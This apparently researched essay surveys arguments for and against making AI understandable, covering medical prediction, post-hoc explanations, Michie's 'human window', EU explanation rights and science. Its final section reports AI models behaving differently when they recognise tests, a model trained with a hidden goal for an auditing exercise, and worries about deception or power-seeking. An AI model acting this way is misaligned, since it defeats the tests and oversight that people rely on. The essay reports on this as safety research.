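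But the calculation assumes that later cases will be like the test cases. The neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein describes in Nautilus how this nearly went wrong at a medical centre in Pittsburgh. Researchers there tried several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients had a low risk of complications and could be treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another method produced rules that people could read, and one rule was to send home patients who also had asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous.

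The rule matched the hospital's records because the hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, where they almost never developed severe complications. The neural networks had presumably learned the same rule, but nobody could have read it from their weights.

Ordinary testing would miss this. Suppose 20 per cent of asthma patients develop complications without intensive care and 2 per cent with it, compared with 8 per cent of other patients. If asthma patients routinely get intensive care, they look like the safest group in the hospital's records, and a program that ranks them as safest will do well on every test that uses those records. But if the hospital starts sending them home because of this prediction, their complication rate will rise from 2 to 20 per cent, and the prediction will no longer be accurate.

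Bornstein's other example is a circuit for distinguishing two audio tones, which Adrian Thompson of Sussex University used software to design in 1996. After rearranging the components thousands of times, the software found a layout that worked almost perfectly with fewer components than an engineer would have used. Some components weren't connected to the rest, yet the circuit needed them. Thompson discovered that it relied on slight electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components. The circuit failed completely when he copied the layout onto another batch of components or changed the room temperature.

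Thompson found these failures by testing, as a reliabilist can point out, but once he knew about the interference, he could also expect trouble in conditions he had never tested, such as beside a machine with a strong electric field. With only a list of passes and failures, he would have had to guess which conditions mattered. Language models fail in new settings too. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora points out that a network trained on formal documents such as Wikipedia can fail completely on Twitter.

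Another difficulty is that a language model, unlike a medicine, may recognise when researchers are testing it, as Anthropic found with one Claude model. If the model then behaves differently, it can have an excellent record in tests and still be unreliable.

In a 2025 review of the arguments about medical AI, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that can't be explained. This seems right, because a doctor who can order another test before treating a patient has a chance to catch the program's mistakes.

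### What understanding could cost

In *What's Wrong With HAL?*, published the year Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, Ford and Hayes (1997) argue that the last thing AI should try to do is build machines that think exactly as people do. They regard Deep Blue as a tool, like a scientific calculator or a steam shovel. On this view, Kasparov's real opponent was a man who used Deep Blue to help him choose his moves, and who did remarkably well for someone who knew so little chess.

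Ford and Hayes think a tool is useful only if it is alien in some way, because people need tools for what they can't do themselves. People have limited short-term memory, get distracted and waste energy on emotional reactions, so a chess program gains nothing by copying them. Ford and Hayes even blame excessive realism for the murders committed by HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. HAL's designers gave it humanlike emotions so that it could be a member of the crew, and it broke down when it had to lie to its friends.

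Ford and Hayes argue against making machines like us, but this doesn't show that we can't or needn't explain machines that are unlike us. A steam shovel is far stronger than any person, and engineers can explain all of it. Ford and Hayes also call Deep Blue "not totally alien", since human players look ahead and evaluate positions too. Their argument also doesn't help much with a machine that passes the Turing test, because it has to imitate the weaknesses they want to leave out.

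According to Bornstein, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton argued in 2015 that insisting on interpretable models may keep them from reaching their full potential, because one purpose of machine learning is to build models that learn from more features than any person could consciously consider. Lipton argued that with enormous datasets, researchers could instead "place faith in empirical success".

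In medicine, lower accuracy can lead to deaths. If a black box detects 95 of every 100 cancers and a simpler program detects 90, choosing the simpler program for 10,000 patients with cancer means missing 500 more cases. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, report that several authors have suggested that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless defend interpretable systems, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that interpretability generally requires sacrificing accuracy.

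An accurate program also doesn't help if people won't use it. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate set of rules that he could explain simply. The company chose the rules, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. If a hospital likewise rejected a more accurate black box for detecting cancer, its patients wouldn't benefit from the extra accuracy.

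Carter, a computational biologist, considers a larger downside. He asks what will happen when machines make scientific discoveries that people can't understand, and he begins with chess. Grandmasters now study chess programs' moves and play better than any earlier generation, although they can't fully understand how the programs play. For a while, people and computers played best together. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers defeated both grandmasters and supercomputers. Carter writes that after AlphaZero, a human partner added nothing.

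He expects the partnership between scientists and AI to be temporary too. AI scientists will have no intrinsic reason to keep to human concepts, and some loss of understanding may be inevitable if we want breakthroughs from them. They may also develop concepts among themselves faster than people can follow.

But Carter still thinks people need to understand what AI discovers. A chess program only has to win, while a discovery about a disease has to become a treatment that laboratories can make and regulators can assess. If nobody can interpret the discovery, it will go unused and be lost among other machine-written results. Carter wants to build an "infrastructure for legibility" rather than slow AI down. This would include new places to store and question AI-made findings, and systems designed to explain discoveries rather than make them. He also wants researchers to track where the concepts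 of AI scientists diverge from human ones.

Carter separates this problem from mechanistic interpretability. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without knowing how a machine found it. Conversely, researchers might trace every step by which a machine chose a molecule and still not know what the molecule does in the body. People therefore sometimes don't need to know why a machine produced a result, if they can understand or test the result itself. This works well for proofs but much less well for advice on economic policy, where outcomes may take years to appear and have many other causes.

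### Explanations that mislead

An explanation may be worse than none, even if providing it requires no sacrifice. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* describes a paper by Boris Babic and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of medical AI. They call a system interpretable if it makes decisions with a function simple enough for people to understand. They call it explainable if it makes decisions with a black box and adds a simpler function that closely approximates the black box's outputs. They think people overrate the benefits of explainable systems in health care and overlook their drawbacks.

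The simpler function can mislead people if it gives the same answers as the original system for different reasons. For example, a black box might refuse loans to people in certain postcodes. Incomes there are mostly low, so a second program that looks only at income gives the same answer for 95% of applicants, and the lender uses it to write letters explaining its decisions. A woman from one of these postcodes reads that her income was too low, finds a better-paid job and applies again. The lender refuses her again because she hasn't moved. If the first letter had given no reason, she would not have mistakenly believed that her income was the problem.

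Developers who build systems to explain AI may not be trying to describe how the AI actually reached its answer. Computerworld mentions that researchers at the University of California and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics built a system that explained in words how a network had recognised an image. The researchers said the explanations "do not necessarily have to align with the system's reasoning process".

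Durán and Jongsma take this objection further. A second program might explain a skin cancer diagnosis by the mole's size, shape and colour, and illustrate the explanation with a heat map or a decision tree. But a doctor has no good reason to believe that the picture shows what the first program did. To find out, somebody would have to explain the second program, and so on without end.

But the chain ends if someone tests the explanation. A researcher can change the colour of the mole in the photograph and see whether the diagnosis changes. By Durán and Jongsma's own standard, a second program with a good record on such tests would deserve some trust, even if no one could explain it.

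Experts can fool themselves too. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski uses a program that works backwards from an artificial neuron to find the image that activates it most. When he restricts the search to images with the structure of real photographs, the program produces faint, exaggerated images of the things the neuron supposedly detects. Without the restriction, it often produces static. Rudin says people could explain a complex model in many different ways, and asks whether they just pick the explanation they want to be correct.

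People who aren't experts can be very easy to satisfy with an explanation. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to push in at a photocopier. People agreed more often if the person added "because I have to make copies", although that was obviously true of everyone there. The empty reason made no difference when the person had a lot of pages to copy, so people do pay more attention when a request would hold them up for longer. A doctor will probably think harder about a diagnosis than about a request to use a photocopier, but a language model can also write a much more convincing false reason.

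*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies to such critics that these explanations, although they only approximate what the black box does, can still improve people's understanding of it, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. A team can be more accurate than the machine alone only if the explanations help the doctor tell the machine's mistakes from its correct answers, because a doctor who finds every explanation convincing will repeat all the mistakes.

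None of this counts against explaining the procedure or giving a faithful reason for an output. Babic and colleagues criticize explanations added to a black box, not systems simple enough to follow directly. The woman with the new job needed a true reason and would have been better off with one than with no explanation.

### Where to spend the effort

Laboratories and regulators have limited time, so the more they spend explaining a system, the less they have for testing it. Zerilli and colleagues suggest regular independent performance reviews for people and machines that make sensitive decisions, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole. For something like a program that recommends web pages, they think a certificate obtained in advance, much like a professional qualification, may be enough. Norvig similarly prefers validation and verification, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team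 has moved towards work with measurable benefits for safety.

But testers have to know what to test, and studying how a system works is one way to find out. At Virginia Tech, Dhruv Batra's group examined a network that answered questions about pictures about as accurately as the best humans. Its designers let it see only a small patch of a picture at a time, so they could follow where it looked. When they asked whether a window had drapes, it started at the bottom of the picture instead of looking for a window, and stopped if it found a bed, apparently because the windows with drapes in its training pictures were often in bedrooms.

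Testing the network on more pictures from the same collection would only have confirmed that it was accurate. Once the researchers knew about the bed, they could look for bedrooms with bare windows and see whether the network failed. They didn't need to explain the whole network, because one partial reason was enough to suggest a much better test.

Engineers also need explanations to repair what they have tested. Arora points out that when a task involves many decisions, as driving does, a network can't efficiently learn which of them caused a failure. People usually understand the parts of a thing before they put them together, so they can adjust the part that doesn't suit a new environment. Without that knowledge, engineers may have to retrain and retest the whole system. This may well take less work than finding an explanation if the program sorts holiday photographs, but each new round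 of testing a self-driving car on public roads puts people at risk.

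## Why might AI need to be understandable to humans?

Engineers who can't explain a failure can sometimes retrain the system and test it again, but the operators of a nuclear power station may have only minutes to decide whether its control system has gone wrong. A doctor may also need an explanation if she has to defend a decision based on a program's advice, and a borrower may want to know why a bank refused her a loan. Some scientists also hoped to learn how intelligence works by building AI, and they can't learn that from a machine nobody understands.

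### Questioning a surprising action

By the 1980s, Donald Michie feared that computers would soon run systems that their human supervisors couldn't question. Michie had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where they often discussed machine intelligence. He later founded Europe's first department of AI, in Edinburgh, according to Muggleton in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*.

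*The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) illustrates the danger with a chess program by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories. It played the ending in which a king and queen face a king and rook. Thompson had worked backwards through all four million positions, found the best move in each and stored the results in a table. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, the program defended with the rook against two strong players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day. Neither could win, although every position they faced was a win for the queen.

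The program kept separating its king from its rook, which players learn never to do. Berliner and Day wanted to know why, but Thompson could tell them only that the move was in the table. He could have added that the move delayed defeat as long as possible, but that was true of every move the program made.

Michie and Johnston then imagine a similar case in a control room. Two supervisors must take over if an automatic system for air traffic or nuclear power breaks down. The system does something bizarre, and they can't tell whether it is faulty or has found a solution they missed. If they overrule it, they may cause the accident it was preventing. Michie and Johnston conclude that a machine's decisions must be "not only scrutable but refutable".

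They compare Thompson's table to writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words give the same answer however often you question them. They say that writing therefore fails the Turing test, and that giant tables of answers will too. Language models do answer follow-up questions, but supervisors would still need to know whether the answers were faithful.

*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) turns Michie's demand into a test. It counts a machine's explanation as intelligible to a person if that person can refute it. One example is a system that looks for Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Neural networks estimate the probability of features such as cloudy patches in the lungs, and a readable decision tree uses these estimates to reach a diagnosis. In one case, the system ruled out Covid partly because it estimated that cloudy patches were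 unlikely. A radiologist replied that it had missed one in the upper right lung.

The radiologist examined 30 explanations and rejected 13 as incomplete or incorrect, although the system's reported accuracy was above 99 per cent. He rejected the explanation in all nine cases where he thought the diagnosis was wrong or was unsure about it, but in only four of the 21 where he agreed with it. This suggests that explanations can help doctors catch mistakes, but he may instead have judged the diagnosis first and marked the explanation down to match. A second radiologist rejected different explanations.

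An older program called PEIRS, which helped pathologists interpret laboratory results, could learn from such objections. When pathologists rejected its reasoning, they added a rule to cover the exception. PEIRS collected about 2,000 rules in roughly four years of routine use. It couldn't go beyond the rules pathologists gave it, but they could always find and correct the rule that had caused a mistake.

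One objection to Michie's argument is that people can keep a machine safe without understanding it. A separate, simple device could stop a scheduling program from sending two aircraft too close together, however the program reached its decision. Explanations can also make supervisors worse at spotting errors. Weld and Bansal cite a finding that merely giving people an explanation for a claim makes them think the claim is more likely to be true.

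Safety devices of this kind are worth having, but they protect only against dangers that somebody foresaw. As Dhruv Batra warned in Nautilus, people who don't know how a system works don't know how it will fail. Michie and Johnston accept, however, that opacity does no harm in simpler jobs, such as allocating resources for a project, if the program does what the manager wants.

### The human window

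A supervisor can also get too much explanation. A program that searches ahead, as Deep Blue did, can print out every position it examined, but nobody could read the result. Michie and Johnston point to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators made more mistakes because alarms, meter readings and printouts overwhelmed them.

Michie and Johnston place programs on a scale. Programs at one end, like Thompson's, store a great deal and calculate very little, so there is almost no reasoning to report. Those at the other end store little and calculate so much that there is far too much to report. Between them is a narrow band that Michie called the human window, where a program uses about as much memory and calculation as a person could. By Michie and Johnston's rough estimates, a person can make about 18 mental discriminations a second and keep about seven items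 in short-term memory.

To bring a program into this window, Michie and Johnston want engineers to build it around concepts that its users already have, even if it then performs less well. They consider the lost performance acceptable because computers keep getting cheaper relative to people. A friendlier screen won't bring the program into the window. They compare that approach to handing out telescopes in Dover so that people can see the Eiffel Tower, when the curve of the earth is in the way.

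In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino connect this idea to a Turing test restricted to a chess ending. They suggest that the human window hints at how a machine would have to represent the game for its thinking to count as equivalent to a person's. Thompson's program would presumably fail such a test against experts because it defended so strangely.

But cheaper computers don't fully answer the objection about performance. If a readable program misses cancers that an opaque one would find, buying more computers may not help. Michie and Johnston assume that machines must adapt to human ways of thinking because people can't change theirs, but people can sometimes learn from an opaque machine. The American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed to beat Thompson's program at first. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again and won, just within the fifty moves allowed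 by the rules.

### Can machines teach people what they learn?

Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, named intelligibility to the user as a further aim of machine learning. In 1988, he proposed three criteria, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as written rules. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would have by studying the data alone.

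The ultra-strong criterion is useful because researchers can test it without relying on anyone's feeling of understanding. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published the first demonstration in 2018. They invented a chemistry problem with the same logical structure as the relation between grandparents and grandchildren, and gave it to 43 students who knew some logic and programming. Twenty-two of them studied examples and tried to find the rule, but only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 on a test about new cases. They then read the rule that a program had learned from the examples, and their average rose to 5.24.

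Practice might explain part of this improvement, but not most of it, because the remaining 21 students, who saw the rule without having to look for it first, averaged 4.33. People can therefore use a rule they failed to discover themselves. However, this rule was very short. In family terms, A is C's grandparent if A is a parent of one of C's parents. Little of what a language model has learned is likely to be so simple.

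Machine-made explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Their program learned a strategy based on counting pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. A player who makes two pairs while the opponent has none will win, because the opponent can block only one. Short explanations that were easy to apply helped people play better than people who learned alone. When the strategy was too complex and lacked shortcuts, people who read the explanation did significantly worse than people who had no help.

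The next question was whether language models could write the explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to teach people how to find a fault with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the possible locations in half. If a fraction p of them lies on one side of the split, the test provides this many bits of information on average:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

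With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while a test that checks a single location provides about 0.54 bits.

Participants learned this strategy on electrical circuits, and the researchers then tested them on circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. Explanations written by language models gave them no advantage over learning alone. Short explanations by experts improved results, but only for people who had performed better at the start. Three language models, two of which had helped to write the explanations, judged them and preferred the ones that had given participants no advantage.

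The researchers call these results exploratory, and the models they used are now old. But the results are a reason to be cautious about any machine that converses well, because its explanations can read well without teaching the reader anything.

### Answering for a decision

David Ferrucci, who had led the Watson project, told Axios in 2017, "I need an explanation." He wanted to be able to criticise the machine's answer, and he didn't want to gamble on a decision without knowing the rationale. People who act on a machine's advice may also have to justify the decision to a patient, a customer or a court, and saying that the computer recommended it doesn't show that they considered the evidence.

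Ferrucci hoped for machines that could argue with people about their conclusions, and said in 2017 that such dialogue was nowhere near possible. Language models can now do this quite well, but they don't reliably give their actual reasons. A doctor can still use a model's argument if it is good and she can check it against the patient's records. She is then responsible for the argument, so it matters less whether the model reached its conclusion that way.

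People who are responsible for decisions often prefer systems they can follow. Michie and Johnston describe a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that doctors used only because their superiors insisted, although it could save lives. Dmitry Malioutov told Nautilus that an insurance company chose his readable rules over his more accurate neural network because it could relate to the rules more. Neither case proves that the preference was right, since people can feel comfortable with a wrong rule, and the doctors' distrust may have harmed patients.

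The pneumonia research gives a better reason for preferring a readable model. Besides the rules and neural networks already described, Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model with this form, which Weld and Bansal explain:

y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The model starts from a fixed number, β₀, then adds one contribution for each fact about the patient and others for some pairs of facts. The result, y, is the logarithm of the odds that the patient will die. The model has 56 components, and doctors can look at a graph of each one.

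In the graph for age, the predicted risk rose steeply after 67, jumped at 86 and fell after 100. Weld and Bansal suggest that doctors may treat patients less aggressively at 86 and more aggressively once they reach 100. In the graph for asthma, having asthma lowered the predicted risk, which was the same mistake the rules had made.

Suppose everything about a patient except asthma adds up to −1.4, which means a predicted risk of about 20 per cent. Asthma contributes −0.4, so the total is −1.8 and the predicted risk falls to about 14 per cent. A doctor who sees this can set the contribution of asthma to zero, which returns the predicted risk to about 20 per cent. The true risk without intensive care may be much higher, but no one can work it out from the hospital's records. Developers could also add a new fact, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, and retrain the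 model.

This kind of correction depends on the doctor being right. The graph for a real medical discovery might look just as strange as the one for asthma, and a doctor who trusted her training too much could delete it. Thousands of graphs would also be much harder to check.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that people usually don't have to sacrifice accuracy to get a readable model. She says readable models are often about as accurate as more complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or a defendant's record. One reason is that a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

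One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its maker keeps the formula secret. A three-part rule is about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone who reads this rule can see that it treats young men more harshly than young women, and can object.

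Rudin's claim doesn't extend easily to language models. Their input is text rather than a short list of meaningful facts, and nobody has built a readable system that converses as well as they do. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero. The researchers could trace how these models did some simple programming tasks, but such models need far more computation than ordinary models of similar ability.

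Developers can still use an opaque network for part of a job and make the final decision readable. The Covid system did this, and Srinvasan and colleagues report that it was about as accurate as a single large neural network. The radiologist could follow the final decision, but when the system missed a cloudy patch, the radiologist couldn't tell why from the decision tree. This arrangement also works only for tasks that end in a choice among a few outcomes, which a conversation usually doesn't.

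People can sometimes take responsibility for using a tool without an explanation of each result. Srinvasan and colleagues mention ARDA, a program that screens for eye disease caused by diabetes. It has gone through a clinical trial and helps select patients in places where a clinician may see thousands in a day. A clinic there could defend its use of ARDA with the trial results. This defence is weaker for a system that gives advice on almost anything, because nobody can run a trial for every kind of question.

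### What the law lets people ask

European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this did not give people a right to an explanation of a specific decision, but the EU Court of Justice interpreted the law more broadly in 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract.

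Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the firm that had assessed her credit, must give her a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles it applied to her data. The Court said that neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that the firm might tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility. If the firm believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs her interests against the firm's.

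The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds rules for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and lending. Demichelis discusses its requirement that developers examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Two other articles deal more directly with explanation:

| Rule | Who can ask | What they should get |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Enough information to interpret its outputs and use it properly |
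| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| Data protection law, as the Court reads it | A person whom an automated decision seriously affects | The procedure and principles applied to their data |

Article 13 mainly requires an account of the procedure, including how accurate the system is and when it may fail. Article 86 is closer to a right to a reason, but it concerns the organisation's decision, not everything that happened inside the machine. A bank could describe how much weight its staff gave to a program's score without knowing how the program calculated it. The Court's ruling is harder to satisfy with an opaque model because the firm has to explain what it actually did with the person's data.

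The ruling already applies, but much of the AI Act doesn't yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 relies on the same definition of high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use before those dates.

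The best argument for these rights is that people can't challenge a mistake they don't know about. If the credit firm had confused the customer with someone else, for example, she would have needed an explanation that mentioned the other person's debts to know what to correct.

However, explaining a decision to one person doesn't reveal discrimination, which may be visible only across many decisions, as Norvig pointed out. The explanation may also distract from more important questions. Demichelis quotes the philosopher Fabio Paglieri, who is surprised that researchers working on explaining AI focus on how systems work and hardly ever ask who gains from them. A borrower might learn exactly how a lender calculated her score without learning that the lender profits by steering people like her towards expensive loans. This is a good reason for the law to require other information too, but she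 would still need the explanation to correct a mistake in her file.

### When a working machine is not a theory

The sceptic in the online exchange about Watson wanted AI to help people understand intelligence. The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar complaint at a 2011 symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He criticised researchers who use statistics to imitate behaviour without trying to understand it. He said they had adopted a new idea of scientific success, which was to approximate data that nobody had analysed.

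Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agreed that engineering success is not the aim of science, but thought it was evidence that a model had got something right. He also took up Chomsky's 1957 argument that statistics couldn't explain why "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical while the same words in reverse order are not, because neither had ever occurred in English. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira later trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text. In that model, the first sentence was about 200,000 times more probable than the second.

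Pereira's model could judge word combinations it had never seen because it sorted words into classes according to how people use them. The model's success is a good answer to Chomsky's claim about statistics, but it works as an explanation only because people understand the model. Norvig admitted that nobody can make sense of a model with billions of parameters by inspecting the parameters one at a time. He thought researchers could still learn from where such a model succeeds and fails, and from how much data it needs.

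The psychologist Michael McCloskey had made a more precise version of Chomsky's complaint in *Networks and Theories* (1991). He discussed a neural network that had learned to pronounce English words and reproduced some patterns in how people read. Its makers could describe its general design and how they had trained it, but not what it had learned about spelling or how it used this knowledge to read. McCloskey concluded that the network was not a theory of reading. He thought such networks could help scientists develop a theory, much as animals studied in place of humans do, because scientists can experiment on them more freely than on people.

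*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a language model from Meta that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on data from 160 psychology experiments. In those experiments, more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models in nearly every experiment. But critics led by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reported that it could also recall 256 digits, when most people manage about seven. This suggests that a model can predict what people do without working the way their minds do.

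Binz and colleagues also used Centaur as McCloskey recommended. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but a simple, readable model got wrong, then improved the readable model until it predicted about as well. The improved model was a short description of how people chose between products, and other psychologists could test it. Centaur helped them find this description even though nobody could explain Centaur itself.

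Many people who build AI don't want to explain intelligence, and a company that sells translation software has to give its customers good translations, not a theory of language. The argument from science therefore doesn't show that every AI system must be understandable, but it does apply to researchers who claim that we can learn something about the mind from a machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also applies it to machines that do research, and proposes that such machines should have to meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion by teaching their discoveries to human scientists.

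An explanation of intelligence may be less tidy than Chomsky would like. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci told Nautilus that understanding in this field might resemble evolutionary biology more than physics. Biologists can explain why finches have different beaks without a formula that predicts the shape of each one.

### Looking for dangers that tests miss

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that people need to understand how advanced AI works because it will be central to the economy and national security. Programmers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line, so training might unintentionally produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power. A deceptive model might behave well in tests, and its makers would then need to look inside it to find the problem.

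Amodei compared the tool he wanted to a brain scan. Developers would scan a model for deception or other faults, try to correct them, and scan it again. He bet strongly that researchers could achieve this within five to ten years, but he thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

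Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thought the research was worth doing, but didn't expect any method to justify high confidence that a model was safe, because a tool that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. He recommended using interpretability alongside other protections, such as monitoring what models do.

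In October 2026, Anthropic has between three and fifteen months left, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or end of the year. It has made some progress. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal patterns that represented being tested. When they suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes behaved worse, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the tests. This is the kind of problem Amodei had in mind, and ordinary testing could easily have missed it. But finding one problem doesn't show that researchers can detect most of them, and the published methods still leave much of what happens inside a model unexplained.

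It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has reached its goal, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems to compare with the ones researchers find. Researchers can get around this by planting a problem themselves, so that they know what there is to find. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with the model without telling them what the goal was. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the experiment doesn't show that interpretability alone would have been enough.
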